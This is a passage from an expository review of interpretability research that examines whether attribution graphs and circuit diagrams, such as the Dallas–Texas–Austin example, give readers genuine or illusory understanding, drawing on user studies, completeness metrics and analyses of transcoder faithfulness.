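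People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust. Truss and colleagues note that the descriptions may have helped people understand the plots, or may have created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. Only a comprehension test could show which of these happened.

Some descriptions also contained reasons for trust unrelated to how the model worked. The description of a heatmap of a faulty circuit board included the finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Of the seven plots, this one had the largest increase in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points, perhaps partly because participants had read that the heatmaps work.

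The difference in this study came from the words, since the picture stayed the same. The labels on a circuit diagram play a similar role, giving a group of numbered features a name like "Texas". If people feel they understand a circuit after seeing its diagram, that feeling may come more from the labels than from the boxes and arrows.

### The same reasoning as a graph and as text

To find out what effect the graphical format has, researchers need to give people the same content with and without it. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with the reasons a language model gives for an answer. Their software turns the reasons into a graph whose boxes contain premises and conclusions, with coloured lines showing which statements support or contradict others. Readers can open and close branches and hover over a box to see its full text. The text version contained the same statements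 under headings and bullet points, so the two versions were roughly informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense.

Wang and colleagues had 204 participants, many more than Hong and Roth, and randomly assigned them to graphs or text and to verbal or visual puzzles. A verbal puzzle might list what someone did at various times that day and ask when they could have gone to the park. In the visual puzzles, people had to work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and find the missing piece. Each person did 15 puzzles, answering each one before and after reading the model's reasoning. In five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

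The table shows the results for graphs minus the results for text. The first four rows are in percentage points and the others in rating points.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | −14.4 | No clear difference |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | No clear difference | +18.6 |
| Wrong answers rejected and replaced by the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
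| Good decisions overall | No clear difference | −16.5 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

On verbal puzzles, graphs made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but people liked them less and felt they had learned less from them. Over-reliance fell by 19.9 points on hard puzzles (p = 0.002) but did not fall on easy ones. The overall reduction is only modestly significant (p = 0.033). People who enjoy thinking hard seemed to benefit most.

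On the verbal puzzles, the graph made people less willing to accept wrong answers, and they had a lower opinion of it. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that diagrams mislead. If graphs always made people overconfident, people should have been more willing to accept wrong answers on both kinds of puzzle. Wang and colleagues also asked people how well they understood, but do not list perceived understanding among the ratings that differed significantly between graphs and text.

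The visual puzzles look more like evidence for an illusion. People found the graphs more engaging and helpful but made worse decisions with them. They also spent about 28 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 37 for text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph gave people a sense of understanding that replaced checking, and compare this to the illusion of explanatory depth.

The errors don't fit very well with the idea that the graph convinced people they followed the model's reasoning. If it had, they should have accepted more of the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Instead they rejected more of the right answers, and over-reliance did not clearly change. They also corrected fewer of the model's errors, but a correction required both rejecting the wrong answer and choosing the right one, so some people may have noticed an error and then picked another wrong answer. It seems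 more likely that the graphs were pleasant to use but little help in solving the puzzles. The result is good evidence that people's liking for a diagram is a poor guide to its usefulness, and weaker evidence that the diagram made them think they understood.

### When explanations improve judgement

Other studies have also found that explanations help. Rong and colleagues report that, in a study by Wang and Yin, people scored higher on measures of understanding when they saw which inputs mattered or how a different input would have changed the decision. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance overall. They also cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. Research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, suggests that explanations help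 most when a task is fairly hard.

According to Rong and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues showed people the workings of a simple model that makes decisions about others, which raised their measured understanding without significantly raising their perceived understanding. This is nearly the reverse of an illusion of understanding, and the calibration gap should have shrunk. Someone who sees how a model works may learn a lot and also notice how much there is to know, as people seem to do when they look under the bonnet of a car.

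But understanding a model better does not always help people catch its mistakes. Rong and colleagues list *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) among the studies in which people found a transparent model easier to predict. In the same study, people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it was wrong. An experimenter who had measured only simulatability would have called the explanation a success and missed the increase in over-reliance.

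These choices of measure and the accuracy of the systems account for some of the disagreement between studies. The rest may depend on whether people can check an explanation against something they can see. In a verbal puzzle, a reader can compare an explanation about where someone was at 5 a.m. with the puzzle itself. An inspector can look at the part of a circuit board that a heatmap marks as suspicious. In both cases people can find mistakes in the explanation, and they do better.

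Explanations were harder to check in the studies where people did badly. In the visual puzzles, people had to turn abstract statements back into shapes before comparing them with the picture, and many asked for marks on the picture itself. Wang and colleagues found that among graphs supporting wrong answers, made-up or false evidence was especially common in the visual puzzles, while graphs for the verbal puzzles more often combined sound evidence with a wrong conclusion. In the grayscale study, people could check an explanation against the picture but not against what the system had received. Hong and Roth's volunteers could not check whether GPT-4 would apply the rule in its explanation to a new question.

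This account comes from comparing results after the fact, and the studies differ in many other ways, including who took part and how hard the tasks were. It also doesn't explain why people in the study by Bansal and colleagues accepted more wrong answers even though they could check the highlighted words against the text. Being able to check an explanation helps only people who do so, which is why some researchers have tried forcing people to think before they see the AI's answer.

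If the account is roughly right, it matters a lot who is reading a circuit diagram. A researcher who can suppress the "Texas" features and see what happens is in a similar position to the inspector with the circuit board. Most readers can check the Dallas diagram only against what they know about geography, so they can confirm that the route makes sense but not that Haiku took it.

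## Studies of people looking inside a model

Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens so that people without training in AI could change something inside a model and see what happens, which most readers of the Dallas diagram cannot do. They compared it with an interactive diagram of how language models are built, and measured how well people thought they understood and how well they did on a test. This makes their study the closest available to a measurement of the calibration gap for model internals, although neither group saw a circuit diagram.

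### PatchLens and Transformer Explainer

PatchLens combines two research techniques, the logit lens and activation patching. The logit lens takes the vector at a middle layer and converts it into token scores, using the step that the model normally applies only to the last layer's vector. This shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. PatchLens displays these words in a grid, with a row for each token in the prompt and a column for each layer. Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. PatchLens users do this by dragging a cell from one grid to another. For example, dragging a cell from the grid for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to the same layer in the grid for "The Colosseum is in the city of" can make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome".

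The other tool, Transformer Explainer, runs GPT-2, a small, old model, and shows how data flows through the model's components. It was a strong competitor. Lincroft and colleagues report that, in earlier research by Cho and colleagues, its users answered questions more accurately and rated their understanding higher than people who had read a blog post or watched a video.

Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned each to one of the tools. Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could explain each of the nine topics covered. The table shows these results converted to the common scale.

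| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Proportion correct (a) | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Mean rating | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Rescaled rating (r) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Calibration gap (g) | +0.04 | −0.09 |

Lincroft and colleagues give the gaps as +4.8 and −10.5 percentage points, apparently because they average over the nine topics, which had unequal numbers of questions. By either calculation, PatchLens users slightly overrated their understanding and Transformer Explainer users underrated theirs. The gaps in the table differ by 0.13, of which about 0.09 comes from PatchLens users' lower scores and only 0.04 from their higher ratings. So even if the difference is real, most of it is not due to a tool making people rate their understanding more highly.

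The difference between the gaps may not be real. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, and the interval for ratings runs from 0.33 points lower to 0.65 higher, so both include zero. Lincroft and colleagues give no interval for the difference between the gaps, but these two imply a margin of error of roughly 12 to 17 percentage points either way, depending on how closely ratings and scores are correlated. That margin is about as large as the difference itself.

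The score difference also depends on some fairly small decisions. A quarter of it comes from one question that used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial does not. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six people, mostly for giving inconsistent answers about their background to qualify. Including them shrinks the difference from 1.22 questions to 0.54. Transformer Explainer users also started out more interested in learning about AI, and PatchLens users had seen more about it in the media, but adjusting for these imbalances left the score difference about the same.

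People's ratings of their own understanding hardly varied from topic to topic, and 15 of the 61 rated all nine the same. The gap between ratings and scores was therefore widest on the topics where people scored worst. People who rated themselves higher overall did tend to score higher, but the study could not establish whether people knew *which* topics they understood. Readers of a circuit diagram need to know which parts they understand so they can decide which to check.

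Participants gave these ratings after the test, which may have lowered them in both groups. They had also rated, before using the tool and again before the test, how far they agreed that they could explain why a language model gives one response and not another. Agreement rose for more PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users, though this difference could easily be chance too. Circuit diagrams are supposed to help people give such explanations, but the test didn't measure whether participants could. Its questions covered general facts, such as whether a model retrieves or generates an answer, and none required predicting the result of a patch.

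Both groups used a visual tool, so the study cannot show what a picture adds to a written account. PatchLens users found their session less mentally demanding, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8, and this was the clearest difference in how people experienced the tools. But they did not rate their understanding clearly higher, which is slight evidence that ease does not strongly inflate people's sense of understanding.

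### Philosophers who became less sure

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens on an openly available model, first to follow a tutorial and then to explore a question of their own. One student, who wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, gave the model a list of pairs, such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

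Nine of the ten students who finished found something that looked interesting. Most said they understood better how models produce text, but their confidence in explaining it rose for some and fell for others. The students who lost confidence had been the most confident beforehand. One with a computer science background wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work".

Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as recalibration, since these students were making competent observations. This is plausible and fits the finding that people gave lower ratings when they saw the exposed parts of a device. But the workshop didn't test knowledge, so it can't show that the lower confidence was more accurate. Regression to the mean would also make the most confident students' ratings fall. With 13 people and no comparison group, there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

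The workshop shows that people can look inside a model without feeling they understand it. The logit lens's grid of intermediate predictions is much messier than a published circuit diagram, and the students saw it as a heatmap, a format ten of them barely knew. Some students said their trust in the technique came from talking to the people running the workshop. Readers could similarly trust a circuit diagram because of the laboratory that published it.

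### Guessing what a vision unit responds to

The largest experiments on people looking inside networks used models that classify images. Researchers drew circuits of these models before circuits of language models, and they often used feature visualisation to work out what a unit responded to. This method starts with an image, usually random noise, and repeatedly changes its pixels to make the unit more active. The resulting picture might be full of eyes or dog faces, and it can look like a direct view of what the network has learned. Researchers hoped such pictures would isolate the cause of a unit's activity better than photographs, in which eyes and faces nearly always appear together.

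Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit. Each participant saw reference images for one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. The references were either synthetic feature visualizations or ordinary photographs, and they included images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it very little. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right half the time.

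Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with photographs, which were meant to be a simple baseline. When participants had only one reference image, the figures fell to 65 and 73 per cent. Synthetic pictures that researchers had chosen for their clarity did not help significantly more than randomly chosen ones.

People were also more confident with photographs, at least when they answered correctly, and about 3.7 seconds faster. They were more confident with the images that helped them more, which is some evidence against the idea that any striking picture from inside a network makes people overconfident. But the experimenters told participants after each choice whether they were right, so participants could learn how far to trust each kind of image. People who look at a figure in a paper don't get this feedback.

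Recognising what activates a unit is easier than predicting how its activation will change when the image is altered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different part hidden behind a square. Participants had to choose which copy would activate the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, hiding the eyes should reduce its activation more than hiding a paw.

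The 323 online participants in this experiment were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, about 67 per cent with synthetic pictures, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other references. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible, a rule that ignores the unit, would have scored about 63 per cent. The references helped, but participants who had them scored only a few points higher than that rule.

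The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different images and procedures. Still, a researcher who had run only the recognition test could have concluded that people understood these units well. Circuit diagrams carry the same risk, because readers may be able to say what the "Texas" box responds to without being able to predict what the model will do when someone suppresses it.

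### Larger models and newer methods

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the recognition test on nine models and found that no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and the most recent designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The largest model had about 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Researchers had some reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret, because a model with more units might not need to use each one for several unrelated things.

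A small change to the test produced the most useful result for judging circuit diagrams. The new photographs had been the ones that activated a unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the models, the researchers instead chose them from the 99th percentile, so the strong example still activated the unit strongly but was no longer the most extreme. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance. People had apparently learned what a unit's most extreme examples look like but not how it usually behaves. A researcher who names a language-model feature after reading the text that activates it most could make the same mistake and mislabel a box in the circuit diagram.

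Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can get the right answer on the recognition test by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, a participant can reject the new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. To test this, they replaced the strongly activating references with middling ones that carried almost no information. Participants should have done no better than chance, but they were right 60 per cent of the time for one model and 53.6 per cent for another. The first model had outscored the second in the 2023 study, by 83 per cent to 80, but its margin over these baselines was smaller, at 23 points compared with 27.

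Colin and colleagues then ran a study without this shortcut. They used sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, extract features that should be easier to interpret than single neurons. After seeing images that explained a feature, some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature was active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people and six models. Four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses. People found their features harder to interpret than those of a conventional classifier of similar size. How well a model performed did not predict how interpretable it was.

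One of the foundation models, DINOv2, comes close to producing an illusion of understanding. Participants were more confident describing its features than those of any other model, with an average confidence of 3.68. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task, 71, where chance is 50 and the conventional classifier scored 86. Participants' descriptions of its features also agreed with one another the least. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can seem easier to interpret than it is.

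That conclusion seems right, but the evidence is weak. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, and the conventional classifier, which was the easiest to interpret, scored 3.61. A difference of 0.07 points hardly shows that DINOv2 fooled people. The stronger result is that confidence barely changed while performance varied a good deal, much as PatchLens users gave similar ratings to topics they knew well and topics they didn't. We also can't calculate a calibration gap, because Colin and colleagues scored descriptions by their similarity to the images and to one another, which doesn't give a proportion correct.

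Synthetic pictures have improved since 2020, but the occlusion test remains hard. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the test that used three networks and a newer method of making synthetic pictures. The older kind of synthetic picture did not help people significantly more than no pictures, and people found a vision transformer, the newest of the three designs, harder to interpret than the other two.

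### Tests of circuit diagrams themselves

A limited search of preprints found no study that showed researchers or lay readers an attribution graph or circuit diagram and then asked them to predict the effect of an intervention or the model's output on a new prompt. The search may have missed one in a journal or online forum. Lincroft and colleagues reviewed related research and say that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability results comes from other kinds of explanation, such as those that highlight important inputs.

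Recent research on features and circuits does involve human participants, but in other roles. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how image models get from concrete things, such as fire, to abstract ideas, such as anger. Participants rated how relevant the abstract labels were to the study's icons. Real pairs scored 3.86 out of 5, and random pairs scored 1.85. This is a sensible check on the labels, but it doesn't show whether anyone who reads the resulting circuit understands the model.

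*DifFRACT* (2026) compares the predictions of attribution graphs with what happens in diffusion models, which make a picture over a series of steps. Annotators judged 4,099 pairs of pictures, one made normally and one after an intervention, without knowing which intervention it was. In one experiment, intervening in the first two steps removed a cat from the picture 72.2 per cent of the time, as the graph predicted, while intervening in the next two never did. The annotators didn't see the graph, so the results are evidence about the graph rather than about how well people understand it. They would make a good answer key for a study that asked people to predict the outcomes from the graph.

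Other studies collect opinions. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialist knowledge looked at pictures of features and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. Their answers measure perceived understanding, since a student could say "yes" and still misunderstand the feature. *ConceptViz* (2025) reports a study of a tool for exploring a language model's features. The 12 participants were computer science students with some experience of research on language models. They would have suited a test of circuit diagrams, but the study evaluated the tool's usefulness and design.

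Researchers also use automated scores in place of readers, as Patel and colleagues did when they compared boxes made by a language model with boxes made by people. These scores take little effort to produce, but they may not measure what readers understand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that established scores for the interpretability of vision features correlate neither with one another nor with a measure based on predicting when a feature is active. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that a language model used as the reader can bypass the explanation when it makes its prediction. A high score would then reflect the language model's ability to guess, regardless of what the diagram contains.

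### Why novices cannot stand in for specialists

Nearly everyone in these experiments was new to the subject, but the people who rely most on circuit diagrams are researchers. Lincroft and colleagues argue that researchers automatically keep in mind qualifications that a result does not show. A novice who patches one cell and sees "Rome" change to "Paris" may conclude that they have found where the model stores the city. A researcher knows the patch shows only that this vector was enough to change this answer, and would repeat the test across layers, positions and pairs of prompts before claiming more. If this view is right, a diagram that misleads novices might not mislead researchers.

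Specialists could also do worse. They may fill the gaps in a diagram with what they already believe about models, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted interpretability plots too much despite their training. Specialists' own published judgements can't settle this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, calls the estimates of how often attribution graphs succeed subjective, and distinguishes them from measurements of how well people predict the results of interventions.

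The vision experiments included a few experts, who had little advantage. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other participants. In the occlusion test, the two experts were the study's first authors, and they beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points. But these tasks mostly require noticing what a set of pictures has in common, which people can do without training. Reading an attribution graph correctly requires knowing that the arrows apply to only one prompt and that the researchers held attention fixed, so training should matter more.

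Giving specialists the PatchLens test would not answer the question either. Most would get nearly everything right, and if a is 1, the calibration gap r − a cannot be above zero. Specialists would therefore look perfectly calibrated or underconfident, however badly they overrated their grasp of a particular circuit. The questions would have to be hard enough for specialists to get some wrong. They would also have to cover a circuit the specialists had not read about, because many already know from the published paper what happens when someone suppresses "Dallas".

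## How much of the computation an attribution graph leaves out

A circuit diagram can lead people to overrate their understanding only if it contains less than they think. Researchers have measured much of what attribution graphs leave out, but mostly for full or pruned graphs, which leave out less than the redrawn figure most readers see.

### How often the replacement model agrees with the original

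The local replacement model's corrections guarantee that it matches the original model on the prompt it was built for, so a test of how well the replacement works has to leave them out. Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test on a small 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder for that model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of prompts.

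The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The test is also strict, because a mistake at one layer carries over into all the later ones.

The figure doesn't transfer directly to Haiku, because the transcoder behind the Dallas diagram is less accurate than the one for the 18-layer model. The average normalised error in reproducing MLP outputs was about 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model.

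Lindsey and colleagues judged that their own graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. They also call their published cases a biased sample, so someone who reads only those cases sees the method at its best.

Even a successful case may not be typical of the model. In one poem, Haiku chose the rhyming word "rabbit" before starting the line that ends with it, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

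### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features they can interpret. Every path of influence that ends at the output starts either at a token of the prompt or at an error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at the tokens:

R = Σ B(t, e).

Here t is the output, e runs over the tokens of the prompt, and B is the table of influence along paths of any length. The software also uses B for pruning.

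The completeness score measures the share of each node's direct input that comes from anything other than error nodes. It averages these shares across nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Completeness usually looks better than replacement, because it gives partial credit. Suppose a graph has a single route, from a prompt token through two features to the output. At each of the three links, the receiving node gets 85 per cent of its input from the previous node and 15 per cent from an error node (the numbers are invented). Completeness is then 0.85, but replacement is

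0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

Almost 40 per cent of the influence on the output starts somewhere nobody can interpret, which a reader may not realise on hearing that the graph is 85 per cent complete.

Ameisen and colleagues scored one example graph, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. With per-layer transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

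The two kinds of transcoder explained each step about equally well, so most of the difference in replacement score probably comes from the number of steps. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. A shorter path gives error nodes fewer places to contribute. That is an improvement if the model takes the shorter path, but the score would also rise if the transcoder skipped steps that the model takes.

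Coverage has improved a little since then. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available model with 36 layers. They allowed exactly 360 active features per token instead of penalising features for being active. These were chosen from all the layers together, so layers that are hard to reproduce could have more.

Over 100 prompts, the new transcoder had an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902, compared with 0.589 and 0.897 for a transcoder trained with a penalty. It also had 20 per cent fewer active features, which should make its graphs easier to read. But about 38 per cent of the influence on the output still started at error nodes.

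The gaps also vary by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the transcoder left 5 to 12 per cent of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Their method reduced the figure for those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Lindsey and colleagues usually find the more abstract features in the middle of their graphs, so a diagram may be least complete in the part that interests readers most.

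Larger transcoders reduce the unexplained variation, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced it by about 11 per cent. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variation would take about 75 times as many features, though they measured the trend over only a fourfold range.

### From the full graph to the figure

Pruning makes a graph less complete. To find out by how much, Ameisen and colleagues treated the deleted nodes as errors and recalculated the scores. These are their results for one prompt about an acronym:

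| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a graph that a person can study. But 55 nodes are still too many for a figure in a paper, so someone has to choose what to draw.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the redrawn figures. These figures deliberately leave out the dull but necessary parts of the computation, so a low score would not mean that the interesting part was wrong. That reason is sensible, but readers still have no score for the version they are looking at.

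An invented example shows how moderate losses can add up:

| Stage | Share of influence kept | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Using features in place of the MLPs | 80% | 80% |
| Pruning nodes | 80% | 64% |
| Pruning connections | 98% | 63% |
| Choosing what to draw | 60% | 38% |

Each stage keeps more than half of the influence it receives, but after all four, the figure contains only 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.60, or about 38 per cent, of the influence in the original graph.

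In practice, the fractions kept at each stage may not simply multiply, partly because the losses can overlap. If pruning mostly removed features that got their input from error nodes, much of the influence it removed would already have been counted as lost. If the losses overlapped completely, the first two stages would together keep 80 per cent instead of 64.

The share of influence a figure includes doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour it explains. The calculation ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the activity of its target, so two large contributions that cancel out count as a lot of influence. A model may also have several routes to the same answer, so deleting one might not change the answer. A figure with 80 per cent of the influence could therefore predict the model's answer wrongly even when one with 38 per cent predicts it correctly.

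No one can multiply the published figures together, because they measure different things. The 50 per cent agreement is a share of prompts, the reconstruction error concerns MLP outputs, and the replacement score is a share of influence within a graph.

### What each omission looks like

Error nodes are the easiest omission to notice, at least in the interactive graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals that asked Haiku to write malware. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

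Error nodes can account for an important part of a model's computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes circuits built with sparse autoencoders in which removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model. The published Dallas diagram does not show error nodes.

Attention is harder to notice because its omission leaves no mark even in the interactive graph. Consider this prompt, which Haiku completes with "Sally":

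"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

The graph has connections from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. These connections are correct, but they don't explain why the model copied "Sally" and not "visiting". Researchers know from simpler models that some attention heads attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word (here, "Aunt"). The graph omits that step because the method used to build it holds attention fixed.

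The same thing happens when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, it answers "B" because of a feature that is active on text following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they had to guess at much of the mechanism. They say that in many cases leaving out attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

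The replacement and completeness scores measure only influence that travels along the graph's connections, so a graph could score 1 on both and still omit the reason for the answer.

Tracing attention is difficult because how much one position attends to another depends on features at both positions, so researchers would have to divide the credit among pairs of features. If 100 features were active at each position, a single attention head would involve 10,000 pairs, and the behaviour might be spread across several heads. Zhuo and colleagues' improvements apply only to the part of the graph that replaces the MLPs.

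An attribution graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, but a model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name suppresses these features, so the graph has no nodes for them. Researchers found this suppression by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, whose name did not suppress the features. Someone looking at only the Michael Jordan graph would have had no reason to suspect that the features existed.

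Grouping features hides differences between them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, although a reader might reasonably assume it is the same part of the model each time. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder captures more of the computation but may need more grouping.

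The number of features in a box matters too. In the acronym diagram, one box that promotes a letter contains six features and another such box contains only one. When researchers reversed the single feature's activity, the output barely changed, and they had to push it five times as far to see an effect. Readers can't tell from the labels alone which boxes are likely to matter more.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, which is printed in the diagram, but its arrows look like permanent wiring. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the fixed connections between features, which don't depend on the prompt, and had trouble making sense of them. Many of the strongest connections for a "say a game name" feature led to unrelated concepts. Some large connections join features that were never active together in the text they sampled, so these connections probably never affect the model's behaviour.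 But when the researchers restricted the analysis to addition, they could interpret most of the connections that remained.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

A graph can leave out a lot and still be accurate about what it includes. To test this beyond a single case study, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, suppressed each feature in turn in the 18-layer model, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ordered all the effects correctly. This is good evidence that the graphs capture something real about the original model.

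When researchers disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Over further layers, the changes in the two models differed more, especially in size. An arrow between neighbouring features is therefore more reliable than a conclusion about a long chain of them.

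Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas diagram by suppressing boxes and by swapping one state's features for another's, and the answer changed as expected. They chose the labels and groups before they saw the results, so they could not adjust the boxes to fit.

But setting features to zero often isn't enough to change a model's answer, so the researchers set them to negative values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zeroing falls short because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required an even stronger intervention. The tests show that the "Texas" features can control the answer when researchers intervene strongly, but not how much these features contribute to the answer on the ordinary prompt.

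The full graph is also less like a chain than "Dallas, Texas, Austin" suggests. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features raise the score for "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" features, and direct connections from "Dallas" raise it further. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that makes "Austin" less likely in places where it is the probable next word. They have seen similar features in other graphs and suspect that these regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know why they are so common. The published diagram omits this feature, so a reader would not guess that part of the model was making "Austin" less likely.

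### Whether the transcoder skips steps

A cross-layer transcoder makes graphs shorter by replacing a series of similar features with one. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this can hide real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders has a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in the first layer. Most of this simplification is useful, but the longer graph also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another, which the shorter graph cannot show. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is less faithful to it, though easier to read.

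Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training encourages such omissions. They built a tiny network by hand so they would know exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d.

The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, which gives a positive number only if both pairs differ. The network needs this second step to produce the answer.

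A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and the others detected pairs that didn't differ. A graph of this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the second step.

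The shortcut pays because of how training penalises features. The penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, and this grows more slowly than the number of layers it writes to. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2,

whereas four features that each write to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. Once an early feature is active, it is cheaper to have it write the later results too than to activate more features in later layers. Training rewards accuracy and sparsity, and a transcoder can achieve both without following the model's steps.

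Lange and colleagues found signs of the same thing in real language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

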